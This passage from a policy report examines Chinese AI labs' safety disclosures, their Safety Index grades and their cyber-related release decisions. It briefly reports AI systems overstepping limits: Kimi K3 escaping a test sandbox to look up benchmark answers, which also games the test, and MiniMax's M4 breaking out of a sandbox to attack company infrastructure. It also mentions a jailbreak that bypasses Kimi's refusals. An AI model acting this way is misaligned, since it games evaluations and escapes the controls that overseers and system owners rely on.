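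### Objections to cooperation

Critics of cooperation worry about China's intentions as well as technical leaks. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He wants a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. The Chinese participants whom Graylin and colleagues met doubted, in turn, that the United States would honour an agreement. Verification lets each country check the other's claims without having to trust it, but it can't help with a promise that nobody knows how to check, such as a promise to test every model carefully.

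Espionage is a risk in any joint project, but both sides can gain information. Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese participants would presumably learn about American ones too. The exchange is most clearly worthwhile when both sides discuss only what they already know, such as incident definitions, and least clearly so when one side is well ahead.

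Another objection is that cooperating with Chinese institutions could legitimise censorship the United States opposes. Graylin and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and that China's safety agenda still centres on controlling information. They reply that an arrangement should be judged by whether it improves on the present situation and gives each side something new to check. A shared test of whether models provide help with pathogens could meet that standard without endorsing any Chinese rule about political speech.

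## What Chinese developers disclose about safety

Outsiders rarely see safety work inside a lab, so a lab's public documents are the main evidence of which practices it has adopted. The originating labs usually release a frontier model with a long report, often called a system card, that describes their tests for dangerous capabilities and their conclusions. Chinese developers also publish long reports, but most of the pages are about building the model, as DeepSeek's papers showed.

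The appendix to the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index lists what nine companies had disclosed about their leading models by 3 June, so their disclosures can be compared directly.

### What the companies published

The institute looked for tests in five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming and other misalignment, and manipulation. A model schemes when it pursues its own goal while hiding this from the people in charge of it. The table shows the number of areas in which each company described at least one evaluation, and also covers elicitation and outside testing.

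| Company and model | Areas with published tests, out of 5 | Describes its elicitation | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | 4 | Briefly | Not specified |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | 0 | No | No public mention |
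| DeepSeek, V4 | 0 | No | No public mention |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | 0 | No | None |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | 0 | No | No public mention |

The three Chinese companies have not published tests in any of the areas, and neither has Mistral, so this isn't unique to Chinese companies. DeepSeek's safety report in *Nature* doesn't change the company's row, because the report was about R1 and did not cover these dangers.

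Despite its zero, Z.ai did run a test relevant to safety. Its technical report on GLM-5 gives a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks that involve finding flaws in real open-source software. Anthropic ran the same benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 and discussed the result in its system card as evidence about cyber risk. Z.ai presented its score as a measure of GLM-5's ability and drew no conclusion about risk. It also did not state how high a score would have to be to change what it did with the model.

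The institute also recorded that Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final safety evaluations. Z.ai evidently ran safety evaluations, but it gave no details of them. In a survey for the Index, it said it had commissioned no outside testing before release. That is a poor record, but disclosing it is useful, because an outsider can't tell from Alibaba's or DeepSeek's silence whether anyone tested their models.

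The institute's reviewers thought Alibaba was more open than its peers about its models' tendencies toward misalignment. They also thought it had properly addressed an incident in which an agent acted without permission. But Alibaba published no scheming evaluation for Qwen 3.5 Max. An account of one incident helps other developers recognise the problem, but customers can learn little from it about how often the next model will do something similar.

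Z.ai did best of the three on incident response. The reviewers found that it had "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure" and measures against threats from models it uses internally. They mentioned no comparable progress at DeepSeek. None of the three had published a whistleblowing policy, which would tell employees how to report a danger that managers were ignoring. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published one.

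The leading companies also have gaps. None of the nine had an independent expert check its safety evaluations. None tested the model in the table with a human uplift trial, which compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Anthropic had run one for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for 4.7. A replicating lab that copied everything the originating labs published about their latest models would still lack both practices.

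### How the Index grades companies

The Index covers much more than disclosure, with 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The evidence came from public documents and a 35-question survey. Five of the nine companies answered the survey, and Z.ai was the only Chinese company among them.

Seven experts then gave letter grades. They included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Each graded the domains closest to their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The letters were converted to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged across reviewers within each domain, then across the six domains.

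| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− | B+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C− | D− | D |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | C− | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D− |

The overall score is a poor guide to which developers disclose most. xAI ranks below Z.ai and Alibaba, even though it published dangerous-capability tests and a safety framework and they published neither. One reason is xAI's F for current harms, where reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of others, including minors. That failure is serious, but it is separate from whether xAI reports its test results. The risk-assessment grades are a better guide to disclosure, and xAI's is slightly higher than the other two.

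Small differences in the scores also mean very little. If five reviewers graded Z.ai on governance and one had given it a D instead of an F, its average in that domain would rise by 0.2 and its overall score by about 0.03, three times the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba. The gap between either company and Anthropic is far too large to explain this way.

The Chinese companies' grades did not rise as their models improved. Z.ai fell from a D in the previous edition (winter 2025) to a D−, and DeepSeek fell from a D to an F. Alibaba stayed at D−. The reviewers used an absolute standard, so other companies' progress alone doesn't explain the lower grades, but reviewers may have become stricter as the models grew more capable.

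### What the grades miss

The institute concedes that it often can't tell whether a company does little safety work or just discloses little of it. DeepSeek, the obvious case, described many safety tests in *Nature* and has reportedly run others without publishing them. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* concluded that the company did not appear to have done safety testing before releasing V3.2. Both accounts could be right, since they may concern different models, but DeepSeek may also have tested V3.2 without disclosing it.

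DeepSeek's overall grade would still be low if it had run good safety tests without publishing them. If reviewers had seen unpublished work as good as the originating labs' and given DeepSeek a C+ for risk assessment, its score in that domain would have risen by at most 2.3 points. Averaged over six domains, that would add at most 0.38 to its overall score, bringing it to 0.85, level with Alibaba and Z.ai. DeepSeek would still have no published framework, and nobody outside the company could use its results.

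Regulatory filings are a second kind of hidden evidence, because a Chinese company does not have to publish the security assessment it submits before launching a chatbot. The institute tried to account for this by giving its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each domain. The institute suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because they deal with the government in other ways.

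However, the filings probably contain little that would change the zeros, because the national standard doesn't require tests for those dangers. The institute thought that the regulatory environment accounted for much of the three companies' scores. If so, the grades may overstate what the companies do voluntarily and understate what they have told the government.

CAICT's 2025 tests of coding models covered the same three Chinese companies as the Index, but most of the public results are anonymous, as ChinAI points out. A reviewer can't use those results to tell which company's models are dangerous or safe.

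The institute selected companies mainly from a leaderboard as it stood on 11 April, and it left out Moonshot, MiniMax and ByteDance. Moonshot made the strongest open-weight model of late 2026, so the Index has no grade for the Chinese lab that came closest to the frontier. The June cut-off also excludes the second half of the year, including two releases that Chinese labs changed on safety grounds.

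Three indicators also suit a Chinese company poorly. They cover whether it reported to a G7 process, in which China has no part, whether it signed a European code, and whether it answered the institute's own survey. But these are only three of the ten indicators in one domain, and they can't explain an F for risk assessment.

### The Shanghai framework

Chinese developers that want to publish a frontier safety policy can draw on a domestic template, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released in July 2025 for other developers to use. It covers risks including cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. According to Zhang and colleagues, a lab following the framework would predict a model's capabilities before training, using the regular relationship between computing power and performance. It would then test the model before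 release and keep monitoring it afterwards.

A lab whose model approaches one of the framework's yellow lines should add protection and oversight before continuing. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release.

One of the biological red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework pairs it with tests such as the biology questions in WMDP and the laboratory tasks in LAB-Bench. Suppose a lab sets its yellow line at the average score of human experts, which is 60% on the first test and 70% on the second. Its new model scores 75% and 72%. The model has reached the yellow line, so the lab strengthens the model's refusals and asks a second team to review the release plan.

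The lab still doesn't know whether the model has crossed the red line. Both tests measure the model's knowledge, whereas the red line concerns what people can do with its help, and a novice with correct instructions may still fail at the laboratory work. The lab could run an uplift trial with novices. If those using the model do far better than those using only a search engine, the lab has good reason to think the model lowers the barrier, and the framework would support withholding it.

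WMDP has no pass mark of its own, so the framework attaches a consequence to the score. Z.ai's CyberGym score had no consequence attached. The yellow line is harder to apply to open-weight models because a lab can't respond with filters and closer monitoring after it publishes the weights. For a lab that plans to publish, even crossing the yellow line may be a reason to keep the weights private.

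The two organisations also used the framework to evaluate Chinese and foreign models and published the results. No model crossed a red line in that first round. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the evaluators couldn't rule out that most had reached it for biological and chemical risks. AI Frontiers calls the work a significant step, since Chinese evaluators had previously paid little attention to strategic deception or to weapons. It cites Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who thought the findings showed Chinese evaluators converging with American and British ones on risks and methods. The evaluators' use of AISI's Inspect software supports that view.

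No leading Chinese company is publicly known to have adopted the framework. Eleven months after its release, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai still had not published any framework. The Shanghai AI Laboratory could apply it to the models it trains, but it would then be assessing its own models.

The laboratory has continued to build tools that companies could use. Graylin and colleagues describe its OpenCompass platform, which covers hundreds of benchmarks, and a plan to test a model's skills, safety and tool use in one continuous process, which its director, Zhou Bowen, presented in July 2026. They also mention ForesightSafety Bench, from Yi Zeng's group in Beijing, which covers catastrophic risks and autonomous agents. A Chinese lab in late 2026 could therefore draw on a Chinese-language framework and plenty of domestic expertise, so not knowing what to test is not a convincing reason for publishing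 nothing.

### Why Chinese labs publish so little

Graylin and colleagues heard compliance and scarce computing power offered as explanations in Shanghai. A shortage of safety staff and the lack of any legal duty to publish could also be factors. These explanations overlap but lead to slightly different predictions.

A lack of computing power does not appear to be the main obstacle to disclosure. Alibaba has far more computing power than Z.ai, yet both got an F for risk assessment. Mistral also got an F, though American chip controls do not restrict it as they do Chinese labs. Many tests are also cheap. At the prices AISI reported, ten full attempts at its simulated network attack would cost about $460 with GLM-5.2 and $12 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Z.ai also had enough computing power to run more than 1,500 CyberGym tasks, which produced a score that could help sell its model.

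The shortage may still affect more demanding work, such as good elicitation, which takes many runs of a model. Graylin and colleagues add that Chinese labs spend engineering time adapting their models to domestic chips, time they can't spend building safety tests. Scarcity might therefore explain why a lab has weaker tests than Anthropic, but not why it leaves out results it already has.

The same applies to small teams. An uplift trial takes biologists, volunteers and months of preparation, so a startup might reasonably do without one, but writing two pages about a finished test is much easier. The Index's reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba some credit for having dedicated safety teams, so both companies had staff who could have written those pages. Team size also depends partly on what a company's leaders care about, so it is a weak explanation on its own.

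The law is a better explanation. According to the institute's summary, China has no binding national rule that addresses frontier risks or specifies how to assess them. Shenzhen requires an assessment of high-risk applications, but the three companies are based elsewhere. A draft standard in Shanghai lists malware, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among the capabilities of concern but requires tests only for help with cyberattacks. By contrast, California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model.

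A legal duty can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic and OpenAI published such results years before California required it. The law may matter more for companies that would rather not publish. xAI published its report on Grok 4.1 in November 2025, two months after the governor signed SB 53 and six weeks before the law took effect. Mistral, which is subject to European rules that have developers report mainly to regulators, has published nothing comparable. Both cases fit this explanation, but two companies are too few to prove it.

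Treating safety as compliance also helps explain the silence, because a lab that does only what regulators ask will say nothing about weapons if regulators don't ask about them. The institute's reviewers criticised the three Chinese companies for leaving existential risk to government guidance, which one reviewer called "complete passivity". Publishing a cyber test breaks no known rule, so fear of regulators probably isn't the reason labs stay silent. They have little to gain from publishing one, and they may have something to lose, because evidence that a lab's open model helps attackers would strengthen the case of officials in both countries who want to restrict such models.

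DeepSeek wrote a safety report for *Nature* but did not include a similar one in its V4 paper. This suggests that the demand for disclosure has to come from someone whose approval the lab wants, though that can be a journal rather than a government.

Foreign customers might push Chinese labs to disclose more about safety. Graylin and colleagues report that these labs earn little at home from text models and that a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad. A European bank, for example, could ask for test results before it puts a Chinese model into its systems. But it would care most about hijacking and data leaks, and would have less reason to ask about pathogens. DeepSeek may face less of this pressure than other labs. Graylin and colleagues report that it is now partly state-owned, has no conventional business model and expects the state to support it.

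### ByteDance's new department

The strongest evidence of change at a large company came from ByteDance in October 2026, when its AI research unit, Seed, told staff in an internal email that it was creating a department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. According to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026), the newspaper The Paper described Seed as the first frontier lab in China with a department of this kind. The department's responsibilities include agent safety and preventing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

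Caijing's *字节跳动 Seed 单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门* (2026) reports that ByteDance's existing Responsible AI team and part of its Chat team are moving into the department. Its head, Yan Lin, reports directly to Wu Yonghui, who runs Seed. That gives safety staff a route to the person responsible for the models, but the article does not report that the email or the hiring notice gives them power to stop a release.

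A day after the news broke, ByteDance Seed advertised for ten researchers worldwide to join its new AI safety team and work on "advancing model capabilities and safety in tandem". The jobs are in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Seed promised the team computing power comparable to that of its frontier model groups. If it keeps that promise, safety work at ByteDance was limited at least as much by how managers divided the company's computing power as by how little of it China can buy.

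Seed gave a commercial reason for the decision, writing that safety and alignment had become core capabilities that determine whether a model can be deployed at scale. Few businesses will use an agent with access to their files and accounts unless it stays within its permissions. But this reason is less convincing for weapons risks, since a customer would hardly notice whether a model could help with nerve agents. Including those risks in the remit suggests some other influence. "Preparedness" is also OpenAI's name for its frontier safety policy, and Wu spent many years at Google before he joined ByteDance, so ideas may have arrived through the professional networks that DiMaggio and Powell describe. TC260 had also published its more explicit warnings about loss of control a month earlier, and a company might prefer to prepare before such warnings become rules.

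ByteDance has another new department with a similar name. In August, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) described a unit for AI data and safety under Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive. The unit grew out of a team that collects, cleans and checks training data. Most of its reported work is still that, so counting the two as equivalent safety departments would be misleading.

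The October department changes ByteDance's staffing and stated priorities, but it doesn't yet put the company at level 3 on the scale of adoption. Seed plans to write model specifications, build a system of safety evaluations and work openly with outside testers. ByteDance would reach level 3 by publishing a policy with thresholds, and level 4 by publishing test results for a named Seed model. It could reach level 6 if independent testers were free to publish everything they found, even against the company's wishes.

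## Two Chinese releases changed on safety grounds

In the second half of 2026, Z.ai and Moonshot each changed a release because of how well the model could hack. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, and Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both decisions reach level 5 on the adoption scale, although neither company had published a policy requiring them.

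### GLM-5.3 and the delayed weights

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up this stage. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai had deliberately added data and practice environments that rewarded the model for finding security flaws. Z.ai had not planned for the model to become so much better at exploiting them.

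| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (exploit tasks solved, out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 therefore matched the American models at finding flaws but was well behind them at turning flaws into attacks. The ExploitGym comparison is rough because Z.ai ran only GLM-5.3 and two Chinese rivals itself and took the American figures from elsewhere.

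Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Subscribers could already use the model through Z.ai's service, but only vetted security partners got the sensitive exploit features. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai had added safeguards to reject malicious requests while allowing defensive testing. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason to delay releasing open weights before.

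The weights came out on 25 August, three days early, according to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze. The model card does not name the partners, report what they found, or describe anything Z.ai changed as a result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a bad finding would have extended the delay. Anthropic's researchers later judged that the model was released without meaningful safeguards. Z.ai acknowledged at the launch that it could not control how people modified or used the public weights.

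The delay could still have helped defenders. Z.ai opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, and offered to scan other projects for their maintainers. But if the maintainers had learned of every flaw at the launch, they would have had to fix about 220 a day to finish in the eleven days before the weights came out.

The licence is nearly identical to the MIT licence but adds one safety condition. If a company sells access to the model as a service and its corporate group has revenue above $10 billion in any 12 months, it must pass a Z.ai security review before using the model commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The condition does not apply to companies that build the model into a product for end users or only relay requests to another host.

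A large cloud provider would need Z.ai's approval, while a hosting startup or a criminal running the model on rented chips would not. The cloud provider probably has the best security staff of the three. The clause may prevent some careless large-scale hosting, but it also gives Z.ai some control over the largest potential competitors to its own service.

Z.ai treated the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash differently. It had first offered the model anonymously, as "Ox Alpha", on platforms such as OpenRouter. When it confirmed the model's identity in August, it immediately released the weights under the plain MIT licence, while the larger model's weights were still unreleased. By 2 September people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and GLM-5.3 94,403 times. Flash has fewer than half as many parameters as GLM-5.3, so it may well be less capable at hacking, which would justify the different treatment.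 But the GLM-5.3 card doesn't show how much less capable, because it gives no cyber scores for Flash.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and data filtering

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarises the post's section on cybersecurity. Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws rose steadily with more training. It traced this to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and security content in the mid-training data, the selected material a model learns from between its general training and post-training. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

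Data filtering usually starts with a program that scores each document for how closely it matches the unwanted subject. The developer deletes everything above a cut-off and trains on the rest. Suppose a lab has 10 million documents, of which 100,000 explain how to attack computers. Its filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It deletes 95,000 attack documents, misses 5,000, and also deletes 99,000 harmless ones. A stricter cut-off would catch more attack documents, but the model would learn less about ordinary programming.

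Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of filter, because the model learns from rewards for completing tasks. If no task rewards a working exploit, training no longer directly pushes the model to build exploits. The model may still learn much of the skill from ordinary debugging, which also involves finding out why a program fails.

Filtering training data suits open-weight models because it prevents the model from learning a skill, whereas refusal training leaves the skill in place and can be undone. To restore a skill the model never learned, an attacker would have to collect the missing data and train the model on it, which is expensive for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A study by the research group FAR.AI, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), found that the model's refusals could be circumvented, so it clearly needs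 such protection.

Moonshot measured the effect of the filtering with an in-house test built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts to run its own code on the target with the usual defences switched on. A version trained without the filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%.

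Filtering removed about a sixth of the new model's gain in hacking skill. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% of the same tasks. The new model would have gained 57.2 points over K3 without filtering, and it gained 9.5 fewer with it. The effect may have been small partly because Moonshot began with K3, whose earlier training it could no longer filter. Hacking also draws heavily on general programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Filtering should work better against dangers that depend on rare facts, as parts of biology do.

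Nobody outside Moonshot can repeat the test, because the company has not published it. The test may also have only 21 tasks. Moonshot's figure for DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash was 85.7%, and all four percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21: 19 for the unfiltered version, 18 for DeepSeek, 17 for the released model and 7 for K3. In that case, the released model succeeded on two fewer tasks than the unfiltered version. If the two versions were equally skilled and their results differed only on those two tasks, the unfiltered version would still win both a quarter of the time by chance.

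The comparison with DeepSeek bears on Moonshot's aim, reported in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), of not releasing open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Moonshot, filtering moved K3.1 Pro from just above an existing open model to just below it. But on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, Britain's AISI found K3.1 Pro comparable to Claude Mythos 5, a level no open-weight model had reached before. Moonshot may have stayed behind the best closed models, as it intended, but it still raised the level of hacking capability available in a model anyone can download.

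AISI's result also can't confirm that the filtering worked, because AISI would need to test the unfiltered version on the same networks. Moonshot chose not to publish that version, so it would have to give AISI a copy.

### The Mythos precedent and the adoption lag

Anthropic had faced a similar decision with Mythos in the spring. As Webster recounts, it gave the model only to organisations it trusted, so they could strengthen their defences, and then developed a version with reduced capabilities for the public. Z.ai's partner programme resembles Anthropic's restricted access, and Moonshot's filtering resembles the reduced version.

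The Chinese labs' copies of Anthropic's approach are weaker in an important respect, because neither lab could suspend access to its model once the weights were public. Anthropic controlled access to both of its versions throughout. In June it suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after the US government restricted foreign access to them, the South China Morning Post reported. OpenAI and Anthropic also require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models, with no end date, whereas Z.ai's restriction on access became mostly ineffective after 11 days.

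AISI dates Mythos Preview, the first version, to spring 2026. Counting from the start of March at the earliest or the end of May at the latest, the adoption lag for restricting a release over hacking skill was two and a half to five and a half months. The lag for a public version with reduced cyber skill was at least four months, since Anthropic's was out by the time of the American restrictions on 12 June and Moonshot announced its own on 23 October. Both figures are close to the capability lag, which is about five months for open weights in cyber skill, based on AISI's match between K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5.

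The lag is much longer if the practice is defined more broadly, as delaying the release of weights on safety grounds. OpenAI did this in February 2019, when it withheld the full weights of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared misuse. It then released larger versions in stages until November. By this definition, Z.ai adopted the practice seven and a half years after OpenAI. The shorter lag is more informative about 2026 because it starts when a lab first had a model with this particular danger. It suggests that Chinese labs reacted about as soon as they had a comparable model, although with much milder measures.

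### Why the labs did it

The labs may have made these two decisions because they accepted the norm, expected Chinese rules, worried about their reputation abroad, or wanted publicity. The order of events helps distinguish these motives.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring | Anthropic restricts Mythos to selected organisations |
| Mid-June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 openly |
| 7 July | Reuters reports Chinese talks on limiting exports of advanced models |
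| July | US officials accuse Moonshot of distillation and raise the possibility of sanctions |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and delays the weights |
| 16 October | China publishes draft export controls |
| 23 October | Moonshot announces the filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro |

Z.ai had good reason to expect rules, since it was reportedly among the companies in the commerce ministry's export talks, which may have covered open-weight models (RANE, 2026). *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' warnings that regulation might soon change. Five weeks later, Z.ai showed it could restrain itself. But a contributor to DigiChina's forum thought it unclear whether Beijing was worried about safety or about losing technical know-how. A brief safety evaluation would not prevent that loss, because the weights would still go abroad.

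The October draft controls, which would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware, are a weaker explanation for Moonshot's decision than their timing suggests. They came out only a week before K3.1 Pro, and Moonshot had to remove the data before it trained the model, so it must have decided earlier. Moonshot could have anticipated the controls, but then the draft itself is not evidence of its motive.

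Foreign pressure is a more plausible explanation for Moonshot than for Z.ai. In July the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of covert distillation on an industrial scale, and the Treasury secretary said that sanctions and the Entity List "will be on the table", as Lawfare reported. The White House also accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips. In August, Kimi K3 drew further scrutiny after it escaped a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online. Three months was probably long enough to change the training data, and a company under threat of sanctions would want to look responsible. Z.ai was already on the American trade blacklist, so it had less to lose. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that models like GLM-5.3 would make attacks much more common, but he said this three days after the announcement, so it can't have influenced the delay.

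Publicity explains much of Z.ai's behavior. Calling a model too dangerous to release immediately also advertises its abilities to customers. Z.ai published its cyber scores with the launch, and its co-founder Tang Jie described the model as "ready for cyber defense", according to KrASIA. Investors were also watching, and the South China Morning Post reported that Zhipu's shares had risen nearly 820% between its January stock market listing and the release of GLM-5.2. A short delay that ended early, with no published findings, is about what one would expect from a company that mainly wanted attention.

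Moonshot's decision is harder to explain that way. Filtering lowered the model's score, and Moonshot published the size of the drop along with a higher score for a rival's open model. Companies seldom promote their products with results like these. Moonshot may still have gained favourable coverage, and its customers pay for ordinary coding, so the lower score probably cost it little revenue.

A lab that accepted the norm would take more care as the danger grew, and Z.ai did. Security researchers were already alarmed when it released GLM-5.2 in June, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai delayed only GLM-5.3, which scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. But it had also trained for the skill it then found worrying, which is evidence against a deep commitment to the norm.

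Signing safety pledges predicted very little about what the two labs did, since Z.ai signed both the Seoul and the Chinese commitments but Moonshot, which signed neither, made the more lasting change. Expected rules and publicity are enough to explain Z.ai's 11-day delay, though sincere concern may also have played a part. Moonshot's change is better evidence that a Chinese lab accepted some version of the norm, but its trouble with Washington would have encouraged the same choice. The case for acceptance will be much stronger if Moonshot keeps filtering after that pressure eases, or when filtering drives customers away.

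### The follower's advantage

Webster's argument that Chinese officials can let American labs meet unexpected dangers first also applies to Chinese labs. By August, Z.ai and Moonshot had seen what a model with Mythos's skills could do, how Anthropic restricted it and how Washington reacted. Webster adds that watching the American response could give officials the confidence to let open releases continue with specific safeguards, instead of banning them. Labs that follow can thus copy safeguards as well as learn about dangers. He mentions data filtering as one such safeguard, though for biological and chemical risks.

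Moonshot turned this position into a rule. It said that K3.1 Pro remained behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months, and that if those models had caused no disaster, a slightly weaker one should be safe too.

But closed models don't reveal the dangers specific to open weights, and a quiet few months may only show that Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos worked. Webster would reply that attackers need more than a model. Anthropic used a skilled security team and a lot of computing power to find the flaws it found, and he doubts that many groups have both and lack only a better open model. This makes a sudden disaster less likely, but it is less reassuring about ordinary crime, where cheap models save labour.

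In December DeepSeek put a similar comparison into a written policy. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek applies separately to each area of risk. DeepSeek may release a model that is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. A model that equals or exceeds the strongest open-weight model needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. If a model reaches the global frontier, DeepSeek may not publish its weights without documented evidence that the model stays safely below the company's red lines. DeepSeek must also test the model without the protections of its own service, because anyone who downloads the model could run it that way.

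Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a cyber test and the best closed model scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 65 falls in the middle tier. If Moonshot then releases an open model that scores 70, the DeepSeek model drops to the lowest tier even though it has not changed. This is defensible for a single release, because a second model of the same strength adds little to what attackers already have. But over many releases, each lab that publishes its weights lowers the requirements for the next. Only the red lines can stop this, so it matters a great deal where DeepSeek sets them.

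The policy puts DeepSeek at level 3, more than three years after Anthropic's first version. Its contents suggest that European rules may have influenced DeepSeek, if only as a model to copy. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) calls it a "systemic risk" policy, which is the European AI Act's term. Its four areas are cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which nearly match the four in the European Code of Practice.

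Ma, writing for the state-run Global Times, also reports that MiniMax withheld some capabilities from the public version of its M4 model in December and offered them to a limited number of Chinese research institutions. In MiniMax's tests, M4 had broken out of a sandbox and attacked the company's infrastructure. Ma quotes a Chinese academic who presents the new restrictions as proof that the companies act responsibly. This approval at home gives other Chinese labs a reason to adopt similar restrictions, whatever the US government does.

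## How replication changes the labs that set the norms

Replication also puts pressure on the labs that wrote the safety norms, because safeguards such as filters use computing power and turn away some legitimate customers. A filter gives real protection while no other lab offers the same capability, but once a rival offers it without the safeguard, anyone the filter blocks can go to the rival.

Suppose a lab's filter costs $10 million a year, mostly in lost business from customers it wrongly refuses, and prevents 50 serious cyberattacks. A rival then publishes an equally capable model that refuses nothing. Forty of the 50 attackers switch to it, so the filter now prevents only ten attacks. More of the wrongly refused customers switch too, which raises the filter's cost to $20 million. The filter works as well as before, but the cost of preventing one attack has risen from $200,000 to $2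 million.

### The marginal-risk argument

A lab in this position may count only its marginal risk, meaning the harm its release adds to what would happen anyway. DeepSeek's three tiers rest partly on the same reasoning, which is defensible for a single release but can lower standards when applied to many releases.

Suppose three labs will each release any model that adds no more than ten serious attacks a year to those that existing models make possible.

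| Release | Attacks a year before | Attacks added | Attacks a year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A's first model | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Lab B's model | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Lab C's model | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Lab A's second model | 27 | 9 | 36 |

Every lab kept to its limit, and the world still ended up with 36 attacks a year. If the limit had applied to the total, Lab B would have had to add safeguards before releasing anything. None of these labs is reckless, but if one ignored its limit and released a model that added 40 attacks, the others could release models nearly as dangerous and report that they had added almost none.

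The argument also holds only if the two models are real substitutes, and a lab under commercial pressure may assume this too quickly. In the joint British and American test, for example, Kimi K3 was far worse than the leading American models at building exploits. An American lab that dropped its cyber filters because Kimi K3 has none would give attackers skills they couldn't get from Kimi K3.

Substitution matters only for misuse. If a lab's own agent escapes during a test and damages someone's systems, the damage is just as great even if a rival's agent could have done the same.

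### Clauses that depend on competitors

Several originating labs and their American rivals have written such comparisons into their safety policies. OpenAI added a clause about competitors in April 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one, and the framework Meta published in 2025 had one too. Anthropic has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do.

| Company | Condition | Consequence |
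|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | "we may adjust our requirements" |
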